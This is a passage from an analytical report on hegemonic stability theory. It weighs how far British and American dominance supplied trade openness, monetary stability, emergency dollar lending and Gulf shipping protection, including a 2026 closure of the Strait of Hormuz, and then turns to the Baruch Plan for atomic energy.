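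The best evidence for British leadership is the 1860 treaty with France, which set off a wave of tariff cuts across Europe. According to Krasner, Napoleon III cared more about British friendship than about trade, so British power helped. But Britain gave every other country the same cuts it had promised France without asking for anything in return, and so gave up its main bargaining chip. McKeown preferred to explain tariffs by the business cycle, arguing that governments lower them in good times and raise them in slumps, when struggling firms demand protection. O'Brien, in *The Myth of Anglophone Succession*, also argues that no European state after 1815 looked to Britain to act as a global hegemon.

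Britain had a more direct effect on weaker countries. Krasner says that it intervened frequently in Latin America and forced India into the world economy. Other people had therefore not chosen much of the openness that Britain created by its own power, which makes it a poor basis for asking them to be grateful.

Six periods and two hegemons are a small sample for testing a theory. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade*, took a statistical approach instead. He measured how unevenly power was spread among the major states at regular intervals from the mid-nineteenth century to the 1960s, and compared this with the share of world output that countries exported. Trade was high when power was either very concentrated or widely spread, and lowest in between. Whether hegemony itself was associated with more trade depended on whose list of hegemonic periods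 he used.

One explanation is that a country needs a large share of a market before its tariffs can force foreign sellers to cut their prices. If no country is that large, tariffs bring little gain, but if several are, each is tempted to impose them. Krasner's theory had allowed for the first case, since he expected trade to be open among many small, advanced states. But Mansfield's data contain only two plausible hegemons, so the high-concentration end of his curve is based on much the same history as Krasner's table.

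Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner had warned that the world economy would become less open and less stable as American power declined. Webb and Krasner tested this against the decades after 1970. The American share of rich countries' output had fallen from 58 percent in 1953 to 40 percent in 1970, and then stayed there. World trade kept growing about 1.4 times as fast as output, almost exactly as in the 1960s. Net international bank lending rose from 12 billion dollars in 1964 to 1,485 billion in 1985. Quotas and other non-tariff barriers did spread, from 20 percent of the manufactured goods that rich countries consumed in 1980 to 30 percent in 1983, but there were no comparable figures for the 1950s.

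The theory survived only if the United States was still a hegemon by then, since otherwise an open economy did not need one. Webb and Krasner could not settle whether it was, because nobody had specified in advance how much power a hegemon requires.

### Money and its managers

Monetary systems show more clearly what a hegemon can do alone, because they have explicit rules that governments can break. Eichengreen used a model of two countries with fixed exchange rates to work out whether a dominant country could make the other follow the rules. In illustrative numbers, a country that devalues gains 60 in sales at the other's expense, but each devaluation also causes disorder that costs the two countries 100 in total, shared in proportion to their size.

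When the countries are equally large, one that devalues bears 50 of the damage and comes out 10 ahead if the other does nothing. But the other will also devalue, because it can win back the 60 it lost at a further cost of 50. Both then end up 100 worse off, and since each can foresee this, neither devalues. If one country instead has 80 percent of the combined economy, the small country bears only 20 of the damage and gains 40 by devaluing. The large one does not retaliate, because it would have to bear another 80 to win back 60. Since the small country's devaluation would cost the large country 140, the large country would do better to pay the small one a little over 40 to keep to the rules.

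In this model, a dominant country is bad at punishing others and has a selfish reason to pay them, so the model doesn't support treating generous payments as proof of a benevolent motive. Eichengreen allows that a large country might still retaliate at a loss to build a reputation that deters others later.

Historically, Britain had even less control. It formally adopted the gold standard in 1821 and remained almost alone on it for half a century. Most other countries moved to gold after 1871, when new silver discoveries threatened to cause inflation in countries that still coined silver. Britain's example and its capital market made gold more attractive, but Britain did not organize the change. The Bank of England was also not a reliable lender of last resort in a panic. In 1890, when a leading London bank was about to fail, the Bank of England had to borrow gold from the Bank of France.

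The system also benefited fewer countries than the theory suggests. When the Bank of England raised interest rates to protect its gold, other European central banks raised theirs and drew money out of Latin America and other poorer regions, where most of the currency crises then occurred. Eichengreen concludes that only the countries at the centre enjoyed the system's stability, partly at the expense of its weakest members. In this report's terms, the system was a club good that pushed some of its costs onto outsiders.

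The United States came closest to Kindleberger's ideal after 1945. It gave Europe 11.6 billion dollars under the Marshall Plan between 1948 and 1952, and accepted European and Japanese exports even when those governments subsidized them. Yet it could not dictate the rules of the postwar monetary system. At Bretton Woods in 1944, Britain won the right to devalue and to control movements of capital, even though it depended on American goods and loans. The United States did succeed in limiting how much it would have to lend. The British plan could have required it to lend up to 23 billion dollars, but the final agreement set the limit at 2.75 billion.

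By the 1960s the United States itself needed help. It had promised to redeem foreign governments' dollars in gold, and from 1965 those governments held dollars worth more than its gold. Each had a reason to redeem its dollars before the others did. Instead, several of them joined the United States in selling gold to hold down the price. Together they sold about $3 billion worth between late 1967 and March 1968, of which the United States supplied $2.2 billion. Eichengreen concludes that the monetary system has always been "after hegemony," in the sense that one dominant economy was generally not enough to keep it stable.

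### A few states together

Snidal explained how a small group of states could provide a public good without a hegemon. Suppose again that a good costs 100 and brings the world benefits of 300. One state receives 30 percent of the benefits, or 90, and another receives 25 percent, or 75. Neither will pay the whole cost, but their combined benefit of 165 exceeds it. If they split the cost equally, the larger state comes out 40 ahead and the smaller 25. Any split in which the larger state pays between 25 and 90 would work. Neither can free ride, because if one withdraws, the other will not provide the good alone.

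If a third state receives 20 percent, the good is worth 60 to it, and any two of the three can cover the cost. Each would then prefer that the other two pay. Hausken and Plumper (1997), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, modelled this problem for the United States, Europe and Japan after American dominance had faded. They found that several combinations of joint leaders could be stable, but that the members would disagree about which of them should pay. A group can therefore replace a hegemon but still lose valuable time arguing over who pays.

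Snidal also argued that a hegemon's decline could leave everyone better off. The extra patrol ship described earlier costs 10 but is worth only 8 to a hegemon that gets 40 percent of the benefit. Two partners that get 30 and 25 percent would together gain 11, so they would send it. A weaker hegemon also has less power to make others pay for what it supplies.

Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, reached a similar result with a model of states that deal with one another repeatedly. More states generally take part as the hegemon weakens, but each contributes less. A very powerful leader forms a narrow coalition of states that contribute heavily, and tends to build institutions. Models like these can only show that cooperation without a hegemon is possible. The trade figures Webb and Krasner collected are better evidence that it happened, if the United States had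 lost its dominance by then.

### Shutting countries out of trade

Governments can keep chosen countries out of open trade, although it has so far counted as a public good. In 1951 Congress told the president to withdraw normal tariff treatment from communist countries, and the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic goods to them for decades. China applied to rejoin the world trading system in 1986 and joined fifteen years later. John Conybeare argued in the 1980s that trade also fails the other half of the definition, since one exporter's sales can come at another's expense. He also pointed out that large countries can profit from tariffs, so by his reasoning a rational hegemon would exploit its partners. If a country buys much of the world's coffee, for example, a tariff may force growers to cut their prices and so pay part of the tax.

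Joanne Gowa agreed that countries can be excluded from trade but thought the critics had overstated their case. Excluding free riders and detecting and punishing cheats takes effort, and each country would prefer that another do it. Enforcement is therefore a public good even if trade is not, and a hegemon may gain enough from it to provide it for everyone. The hegemon may also forgo the short-term gain from a tariff, because partners who expect exploitation will be less willing to trade with it later.

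Gowa thought the theory had mainly neglected security. Trade makes a partner richer, and a richer partner can afford a larger army, which is welcome in an ally but dangerous in a rival. She and Mansfield tested this in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993) with eighty years of trade figures starting in 1905. Allies traded much more with one another than other pairs of countries did, and the difference was greater when the world was divided into two blocs. Webb and Krasner noticed the same pattern in American policy. The United States gave up exports to keep useful goods from the Soviet bloc, but let its allies grow faster than it did because their growth strengthened its own side.

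For most of the Cold War, the open economy was largely a club good for American allies. An American official could reasonably remind West Germany of what it had gained from this economy, but not Poland, whose exclusion was, if anything, part of the policy.

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane accepted that American dominance had helped create the postwar trade and monetary institutions, but argued that they were easier to maintain than to build. Governments that expect to deal with one another for decades can deter cheating by threatening to retaliate later. Institutions help them cooperate, because shared rules make cheating easier to recognize and regular meetings make bargains easier to reach. A government that breaks its word on one issue also finds it harder to get agreement on the next.

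Events fitted Keohane's argument for a long time. Rich countries agreed on another large round of tariff cuts in 1979, well after the American lead had narrowed. World trade shrank by about 12 percent in 2009, but no tariff war like that of the 1930s followed. However, the United States remained the largest economy throughout, so these cases can't fully separate the effect of institutions from that of American power. Keohane was also thinking of a hegemon that grows weaker, and institutions that can survive this may still collapse if the hegemon opposes them.

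### Dollars in a panic

In 2008 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, did act as Kindleberger's lender of last resort. European banks had used short-term dollar loans to buy large amounts of American mortgage securities. When lenders stopped renewing these loans, the banks urgently needed dollars, which their own central banks could not create.

The Federal Reserve supplied dollars through currency swaps. It might, for example, send the European Central Bank 10 billion dollars and receive 8 billion euros, at an exchange rate of 1.25 dollars to the euro. The two agree to reverse the exchange three months later at the same rate, even if the market rate has changed. The European Central Bank lends the dollars to banks in its area against collateral. After three months it returns the 10 billion with interest, about 25 million dollars at 1 percent a year, and gets its euros back. If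 a bank fails to repay, the European Central Bank bears the loss. The Federal Reserve could lose money only if the European Central Bank defaulted, and even then it would keep the euros.

The Federal Reserve opened the first of these swap lines in December 2007, offering 20 billion dollars to the European Central Bank and 4 billion to the Swiss National Bank. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed the following September, it extended lines to fourteen central banks and removed the limits for those of the euro area, Britain, Japan and Switzerland. Borrowing peaked at about 583 billion dollars in December 2008, more than a quarter of the Federal Reserve's assets. When the pandemic caused another rush for dollars in March 2020, the same fourteen central banks had access, and borrowing peaked at about 449 billion in late May, roughly half of it by Japan. The central banks repaid everything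 they borrowed in both crises.

Saleem Bahaj and Ricardo Reis explain in *Central Bank Swap Lines* (2022) that the lines calmed markets by limiting what banks pay for dollars in the private market. A bank that can get dollars from its own central bank has little reason to pay much more than the price of a swap elsewhere. No other lender could have done this on the same scale. The International Monetary Fund could lend only about 250 billion dollars in 2008, and it cannot create dollars.

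The United States had a large stake of its own. Foreign banks without dollars would have had to dump American securities and stop lending to American companies, and many American mortgages carried interest rates that rose with the cost of dollars in London. Timothy Geithner, then head of the Federal Reserve's New York branch, told colleagues at a Fed meeting in October 2008 that issuing the world's reserve currency brought burdens, according to the published transcript. He added that the United States had no obligation to help other countries with their dollar problems, but had an interest in doing so.

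That interest also influenced who got the money. At the October meeting the committee approved lines of 30 billion dollars each for Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore. Its staff favoured economies that were large, well run and suffering from a crisis that had begun elsewhere. Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha found in *Selective Swap Arrangements and the Global Financial Crisis* (2010) that the amount American banks had lent to an emerging economy best predicted whether it received a line.

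Indonesia asked for a swap line and did not get one. Iceland did not get one either, although Sweden, Norway and Denmark did. Iceland's banks had grown to roughly ten times the size of its economy, which gave sound reasons to doubt that it could repay, and its three big banks all collapsed in October 2008. It then borrowed from the International Monetary Fund and its Nordic neighbours. In 2020 the Federal Reserve also began letting many other central banks obtain dollars overnight in exchange for US Treasury securities they already owned. This mostly helped countries with large reserves. Turkey, which was running short of reserves, asked for a swap line but did not get one.

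Emergency dollars are therefore a club good, and the Federal Reserve chooses the members. Outsiders also benefited from the calmer markets that followed, and to that extent the Federal Reserve supplied a public good. The borrowers have already repaid the loans with interest, so they owe the United States nothing further. They agreed only to the terms of a loan, not to American direction on other subjects. The officials who chose between South Korea and Indonesia answered to Congress, under a law that sets them goals for the American economy. They were entitled to lend as they did, but they were not acting as the world's representatives, and Geithner did not claim that they were.

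### When leverage helps and when it extracts

In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2023), Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger modelled how a country that can refuse others dollars, software or market access can use that power for good or ill. Suppose a firm in another country could gain 10 by defaulting on a foreign lender, and would lose only 6 if that lender then cut it off. The lender expects a default and refuses a useful loan. Now suppose the hegemon adds a threat to cut the firm off from software worth 7 to it. The firm would now lose 13 by defaulting, so it will repay, and the lender can safely lend.

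But the threat is stronger than the loan requires. The firm would accept a further burden of up to 3 before it preferred to default, and the hegemon can use this margin to demand higher prices, a boycott of a rival's products or a political favour. It can also push foreign firms to reorganise in ways that make them more dependent on it. Clayton and his colleagues conclude that a hegemon adds value to the world economy by enforcing agreements and destroys value by tilting the economy in its own favour. Which effect is larger depends on the case. A hegemon that keeps most of the gains can still truthfully say that it made the loan possible.

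Fernando Broner and colleagues take a more favourable view in *Hegemonic Globalization* (2025). They draw on the same British and American eras as the earlier theorists and argue that a dominant state encourages trade by bringing other countries' policies closer to its own. They may well be right about the volume of trade, but as with Lake's evidence on American authority, countries could align their policies out of fear rather than agreement.

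The Argentine rescue of October 2025 is a recent example of emergency lending used as leverage. The US Treasury offered Argentina a swap line of 20 billion dollars, and President Trump said that the United States would not be generous if his ally, President Javier Milei, lost that month's legislative elections. The lending technique was much the same as in 2008, but this time an American president publicly linked the help to how Argentines voted.

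Countries can protect themselves by finding other suppliers. In a companion paper, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger estimate that American power rests mainly on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing. A hegemon's leverage grows fastest as it approaches control of the whole supply, so a country can become much safer by getting even a modest share from elsewhere. But a payment system is more useful the more people share it, so the country has to weigh that safety against the usefulness it gives up. If many countries build separate systems without coordinating, each may have good reason to, yet together they can end up poorer than if they had shared one. Clayton and his colleagues find, much as Ikenberry argued, that a hegemon can therefore benefit from committing in advance to use less pressure.

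## Protecting shipping in the Persian Gulf, 1987 to 2026

Open sea lanes look more like a public good than emergency dollar lending does, because the Federal Reserve can refuse to lend to a particular country, while a navy that clears mines from a strait clears them for every ship. Mandelbaum and Carney both listed open sea lanes among the benefits of American power, and keeping them open was still a goal of the 2025 security strategy. The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Until February 2026, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas passed through it.

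### Escorts for Kuwait's tankers

During the Iran–Iraq war of 1980 to 1988, each side attacked ships that carried the other's trade. Iraq began the attacks to cut off Iran's oil income. Iran retaliated against ships serving Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, which were helping to pay for Iraq's war. In late 1986 Kuwait asked both superpowers for protection, and the Soviet Union offered to lease it tankers. The Reagan administration did not want the Soviet navy guarding Gulf oil, so it agreed to register eleven Kuwaiti tankers as American ships and escort them. *The Limits of Opposition* (2018) describes this as the first bulk reflagging in American history, with an almost entirely geopolitical purpose. President Reagan cited freedom of navigation and opposition to the Soviet Union as his reasons.

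On the first convoy, in July 1987, the tanker *Bridgetown* hit an Iranian mine. Its escorts, which a mine could have damaged far more badly, followed behind it for the rest of the trip. American forces later captured an Iranian ship laying mines and attacked Iranian oil platforms. In April 1988, after a mine nearly sank an American frigate, American forces sank or crippled two Iranian frigates and a missile boat in one day. *Better Lucky Than Good* (Kelley, 2007) treats the operation as gunboat diplomacy, the use of limited naval force to influence another government.

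The navy lost none of the tankers it escorted, but the Gulf did not become safer at first. In *The Tanker War* (1988), the naval analyst Ronald O'Rourke counted 91 Iranian attacks on ships in 1987, up from 45 in 1986, and 88 Iraqi attacks, up from 66. American warships initially defended only ships under the American flag, so their protection was a club good. In April 1988 the administration extended this protection to neutral ships that came under attack and asked for help.

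The United States did little about Iraq's attacks on ships trading with Iran, even after an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* in May 1987 and killed 37 sailors. The administration could argue that pressure on Iran was the quickest way to make the Gulf safe for everyone, because Iraq had accepted the Security Council's July 1987 call for a ceasefire and Iran had not. That may be right, but in the meantime the United States was protecting only one side's trade.

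### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner on its way from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard, including 66 children. The cruiser had entered Iranian waters while fighting gunboats. Its crew mistook the plane for a fighter diving to attack them, although the airliner was climbing along a normal civilian route. Reagan expressed deep regret but called the shooting a proper defensive action. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, without accepting legal responsibility.

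Iran accepted the ceasefire two weeks after the disaster, and some historians think its leaders took the shooting as a sign that the United States was entering the war. If so, the mistake may have helped end a conflict that had killed hundreds of thousands of people. But that does not cancel what the United States owed the passengers' families. Cheaper petrol in Osaka does not compensate a widow in Bandar Abbas, so calculating the world's net gain can hide a debt to particular people.

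In 2003 the International Court of Justice found that the United States could not justify its attacks on Iran's oil platforms as necessary to protect its essential security interests. The court also rejected Iran's claim for compensation, because the platforms had not been supplying trade between the two countries when they were attacked. The United States had escorted Kuwait's tankers at Kuwait's invitation, but Kuwait could not authorize attacks on Iranian property.

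### Who pays to protect Gulf oil

GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, reported in 1987 that the military expected to spend an extra $69.0 million on protecting the eleven tankers from July to September, or about $68,000 per tanker per day. This estimate excludes the cost of ships and crews that the navy would have paid for anyway. Most disagreement about the price of American protection is over how much of that cost to count.

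Mark Delucchi and James Murphy (2008) estimated that if the Persian Gulf had no oil, the United States could eventually have spent 27 to 73 billion dollars a year less on defence, in 2004 prices. Roger Stern (2010) put the cost of American forces in the Gulf at about 500 billion dollars for 2007 alone, largely because he assigned the Gulf a much bigger share of the navy's general expenses. An aircraft carrier can serve in the Gulf one year and the Pacific the next, so there is no single correct way to divide its cost between regions. A hegemon seeking payment from other countries would have a reason to prefer Stern's method because it produces a higher figure.

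In 2024 Asian buyers took 84 percent of the crude that passed through the Strait of Hormuz, and China received about a third of its oil that way. The United States imported roughly half a million barrels a day from the Gulf, about 2 percent of its consumption. In 2019 President Trump asked why Americans were protecting the shipping lanes of China, Japan and others for "zero compensation." But the United States would gain from an open strait even if it bought no Gulf oil, because oil has a world price and a disruption in the Gulf raises American prices too.

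Trump was also wrong about compensation. Other countries covered about 54 billion of the 61 billion dollars that the 1991 war to expel Iraq from Kuwait cost the United States. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait paid the most, but Japan gave about 10 billion and Germany more than 6 billion. Qatar has since spent over 8 billion dollars developing the air base that American forces use there. British, French, Italian, Dutch and Belgian warships helped to protect shipping or clear mines in 1987 and 1988, and India has kept warships near the Gulf since 2019. The payments have been irregular, and more have come from countries that export oil than from those that import it. China, the largest buyer of Gulf oil, has paid the United States nothing for protecting shipping and has never had a vote on where American ships go.

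### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, after talks about Iran's nuclear programme had failed, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Within hours, Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned ships by radio not to enter the Strait of Hormuz. They attacked merchant ships with drones, missiles and speedboats, and laid mines. Insurers withdrew cover, and tanker traffic fell almost to nothing.

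Iran then began to choose who could pass. In late March it said that ships from China, Russia, India, Iraq and Pakistan could use the strait, and Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines later negotiated access. One ship paid 2 million dollars. In May Iran set up an agency to issue permits, trying to turn the strait into a club good with admission under its control. By then the United States was also excluding ships. It had begun to blockade Iran's ports on 13 April, after peace talks failed, but it let ships sail to and from other Gulf countries.

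In June the two governments signed an agreement to end the war, but it collapsed in early July after Iran attacked several ships. Trump reimposed the blockade and threatened to bomb power plants and bridges unless Iran resumed negotiations (Tan, *Iran-linked vessels pass through Hormuz ahead of US blockade*, 2026). By mid-August the United States said it could continue the blockade indefinitely, and Iran was attacking ships it accused of crossing without its permission (Saul, Stewart and Ali, *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*, 2026).

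Brent crude, the main international oil price, peaked at 126 dollars a barrel in the spring and fell to about 72 on 1 July, during the truce. It closed above 116 dollars in late October, when talks were deadlocked. Iran wanted the United States to lift the blockade, while the United States wanted free passage through the strait and concessions on Iran's nuclear programme (Hislop, 2026, *Iran Hormuz Talks Stall as Oil Tops $116*).

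Poor importing countries had the least protection. In March the 32 members of the International Energy Agency, mostly rich countries, agreed to release 400 million barrels of oil from their emergency reserves. Governments hold no such shared reserves of fertilizer, though up to 30 percent of the fertilizer traded internationally normally passes through the strait. The price of urea, a common nitrogen fertilizer, had risen by half by late March. In October the International Chamber of Commerce warned that grain prices could rise by as much as 80 percent in some regions if the disruption continued. It considered the Philippines, which imports up to 90 percent of its fertilizer, especially vulnerable.

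Some countries gained from the war. The New York Times calculated that in the first ten weeks the United States earned about 50 billion dollars more from fuel exports than a year earlier, and Russia over 15 billion more. But American drivers paid higher prices. The world economy held up better than many people had feared. In July the International Monetary Fund still expected it to grow by 3 percent in 2026, because spending on artificial intelligence was offsetting much of the damage from expensive oil.

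### The strait in December

By 2 December, 150 attacks on ships in the Gulf and the strait that year had killed 26 people, according to figures the head of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, gave the Security Council (Ship & Bunker's *IMO Seeks UN Security Council Support to Address Rising Threats to Shipping* (2026)). About eight ships a day were crossing with transponders that could be tracked, 6 percent of the pre-war rate of 138 (EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026)). Ships still trying to cross used a narrow corridor off Oman that American forces patrolled.

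Such counts make the strait look emptier than it is, because many tankers switch their transponders off. Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that in early October satellite tracking picked up less than one tanker a day, 99 percent below normal, while estimated crude exports through the strait were only about 40 percent below normal. Most of the tankers carrying this crude had naval escorts or were shuttling oil to larger ships waiting outside the strait. The American navy had also overseen mine removal, so it was providing real protection, though shipping remained far more dangerous and expensive than before the war.

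Neither side seemed close to a settlement. On 1 December Brent rose almost 5 percent to $94.79, and Trump said the United States no longer saw a need for an agreement with Iran (EconoTimes' *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices* (2026)).

### What importing countries said and did

In March Trump demanded that China and the members of NATO help reopen the strait. The allies that responded wanted it open, but most would not join a war they had not chosen. Japan and Australia declined to send ships, and Germany, Italy and Spain ruled out joining the fighting. France was willing to escort merchant ships only after the war. At the end of the month Trump told countries short of fuel to fend for themselves. Britain hosted talks among about fifty countries in April and in May sent a warship, drones and fighter aircraft for a defensive mission.

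Several Asian governments bargained with Iran instead. India obtained passage for some of its tankers and had its own warships meet them on the other side. It had a great deal at stake, since about 10 million Indians live and work in the Gulf and send home more than 52 billion dollars a year, according to The Pioneer's *India condemns attacks on vessels in Strait of Hormuz at UNSC* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Attacks On Commercial Shipping, Seafarers Must Cease Immediately* (2026) reports that attacks on merchant ships in the Middle East and the Black Sea had killed 20 Indians by early December. American forces also killed three Indian sailors in June, when American aircraft enforcing the blockade disabled a tanker in the Gulf of Oman.

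China wanted the strait open but opposed the American way of opening it. In April, China and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on protecting shipping, even after Bahrain had weakened it by removing language that would have allowed force. When Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, the White House said they had agreed that the strait "must remain open to support the free flow of energy." China said in its own statement that the war "should never have happened," and its foreign minister called for a swift reopening while the ceasefire held (TRT World's *Trump-Xi summit*). To Vima (2026) noted that China showed little sign of giving up Iranian oil, which the American blockade was meant to stop.

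The two presidents had therefore agreed that everyone needed the strait, but they had not agreed on who should police it or whether Iran's trade should pass. An American official could cite the summit to show that open passage is a common interest, but not to show that China had accepted American direction.

### Who lost the open strait?

A defender of the war would say that the United States was removing a danger to everyone. Iran had attacked tankers in the 1980s and seized a British-flagged one in 2019. It had enriched uranium close to weapons grade before the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. With a nuclear weapon, it might have closed the strait whenever it liked, because no navy would have dared to reopen it. On this view, the disruption of 2026 was worth accepting to avoid a permanent threat. Iran also chose to fire on sailors from India, Thailand and other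 countries that had not attacked it. The American ambassador to the United Nations argued that no country may "hold the world hostage" because it lies beside a strait.

But ships were crossing freely the day before the war. Trump's military advisers had warned him that Iran might respond by closing the strait. He expected Iran to give in first, and thought American forces could reopen the strait if it did not. After nine months they had only partly done so. Before the war, Iran had often threatened to close the strait but had never done so for long, partly because it needed the route for its own exports and partly because it feared American retaliation. Once the bombing began, Iran had less to lose by closing it.

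Both accounts can be largely correct. Iran is responsible for its attacks on neutral ships, and the United States shares responsibility for a result that its own generals had foreseen. The United States may have been right to act against Iran before the threat grew, but it cannot charge other countries for helping to contain the harm its action caused them.

Whether the war removed a larger danger depends partly on whether Iran ends up less able to threaten shipping. In December it was still attacking ships and demanding that they get its permission, which it had not done before the war. That could change if the blockade forces a settlement. The *Iran Shipping Update* (2026) from UANI, an American group that campaigns against Iran, reports that the blockade has significantly limited Iran's oil exports.

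The events also show a limit on what a hegemon can supply. Safe passage is partly a weakest-link good, since one coastal state with enough drones and mines can disrupt it despite the world's strongest navy. The United States could do a great deal to deter Iran, but safe passage still depended on Iran's restraint.

The blockade rests on a different right, that of a country at war to stop neutral ships from reaching enemy ports, much as British officers searched neutral ships during the Napoleonic Wars. In November American commanders warned that they might also use force against ships taking on cargo transferred from Iranian vessels. Any authority the law of war gives them over a Panamanian captain comes from their country being at war, and a country that had never protected a sea lane would have the same right.

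### Counting harms as well as benefits

Suppose American patrols were worth 10 a year to an importing country from 1988 to 2025, and its fair share of their cost was 3 a year. Over those 38 years it gained 380 and owed 114. In 2026 the closure cost it 60. An American official could point out that the country was still far better off overall. But if the United States was responsible for half the loss, the country could deduct 30 from what it owed, leaving 84. If the bill covered only the six years from 2020 to 2025, the country would owe 18, and after the same deduction the United States would owe it 12.

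The choice of period can therefore decide who owes whom. The fairest rule for repayment is that a provider must count harms over the same period as the services it charges for. If the United States wants payment for four decades of patrols, it must include 2026 and subtract what importers have already paid, such as Japan's 10 billion dollars. Importers, in turn, must include the quiet years before 2026.

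Higher oil prices could quickly cost buyers more than the United States spends on a year of protection. The world uses roughly 100 million barrels of oil a day, so each 10-dollar increase in the price moves about a billion dollars a day from buyers to sellers. About four months of that would equal the higher of Delucchi and Murphy's estimates of annual American spending on protection, adjusted for inflation. Most of the money is a gain to sellers, including American oil companies, but their gains don't help a Filipino farmer who cannot afford fertilizer.

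If the United States argues that others should follow its judgment about the Gulf because it has better foresight, its most recent decisions matter more than the convoys of 1987 because they show how its present leaders judge risks. The decades in which the strait stayed open are good evidence that American deterrence helped, but the mistaken expectation that Iran would give in is evidence against trusting American judgment about when to go to war.

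None of this makes the current escorts wrong. Because the United States helped create the danger, it has a stronger duty to protect merchant ships that want its help and a weaker claim to payment. It could also support the International Maritime Organization's plan to evacuate stranded crews, who had no part in deciding to go to war.

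## Two American offers to share a technology: the Baruch Plan and Intelsat

Countries that relied on the Strait of Hormuz had no vote on what the United States did there. Twice after the Second World War, however, the United States offered other countries a share in running a technology in which it led the world. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. In 1964 it proposed a jointly owned communications satellite system, and Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia accepted. American leaders presented each offer as a service to the whole world, and the terms show how much control they were willing to give up to provide it.

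### A self-appointed trustee

On 9 August 1945, the day an American plane dropped the second atomic bomb on Japan, President Truman told Americans in his *Radio Report to the American People on the Potsdam Conference* (Truman 1945) that the bomb was "too dangerous to be loose in a lawless world." He said that Britain, Canada and the United States knew how to make it and would keep the method secret until they found a way to control the weapon. "We must constitute ourselves trustees of this new force," he said, to prevent its misuse and turn it to the service of mankind. In an October speech reported in Time's *The Presidency*, he called possession of the bomb "a sacred trust."

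A trustee manages property for someone else's benefit and so has standing to decide on that person's behalf. Usually the property's former owner or a court appoints the trustee, the beneficiaries can demand to see the accounts, and a judge can dismiss a trustee who abuses the position. Truman's trustees appointed themselves, and nobody could dismiss them. His best reason was that somebody had to look after the secret until there was a safe way to share it. This justifies keeping the bomb only for a time, so the strength of the argument depends on how seriously the United States looked for someone to hand the bomb over to.

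Some of Truman's advisers doubted that the secret would last long. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, predicted in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who headed the bomb project, thought it might last as long as twenty. If Bush and Conant were right, the United States would give up little by sharing control, because it would soon lose its monopoly anyway.

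### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. The next month the Soviet Union agreed that the United Nations should set up a commission to work out the details. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the one change the Soviets asked for was that the commission answer to the Security Council on matters of security. The Soviet Union had a veto there, while most members of the General Assembly leaned toward the United States.

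Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the work on an American proposal. His committee recruited five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority chaired the group. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that inspection alone would fail to enforce a ban on bombs, because most of the steps in making fuel for a power station are also steps in making a bomb. A single plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of the country's scientists. Inspectors could also miss a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. As long as countries ran their own plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first.

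The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so control could begin at the mine. Countries could still use small research reactors and radioactive tracers under licence. Inspection would become much simpler, because any uranium mine or large plant outside the Authority's ownership would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, it would alarm the others, which would still have plants of their own.

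The United States would share its knowledge in stages, beginning with theory and ending with the design of the bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival one of the five years it would need to build a bomb. The United States did not have to stop making bombs when the Authority opened. Barnard and colleagues left the date for stopping to later negotiation. If the scheme collapsed during the transition, they assured readers, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons," because its plants would still be on American soil. They expected the American monopoly to disappear with or without a treaty.

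### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised several presidents, to present the proposal to the UN commission. In his speech on 14 June 1946, printed as *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch kept the Authority and its inspectors but added punishments, which the consultants had left out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. He listed five crimes, such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the penalty, arguing that "the bomb does not wait upon debate." The rule was formally equal, since the United States would also lose its veto on this subject, but the Americans, unlike the Soviets, could expect to be in the majority on most votes.

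The order of events also favoured the United States. It would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the control system was working and the punishments were in place. In *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, Gromyko (1946) sent Moscow the final wording that Baruch proposed that December, under which the UN commission would decide when each stage was complete. This was a real concession, because the Americans would not be the sole judges of when they had to disarm. But the Soviet delegation could reasonably reply that the United States and countries friendly to it held ten of the commission's twelve seats.

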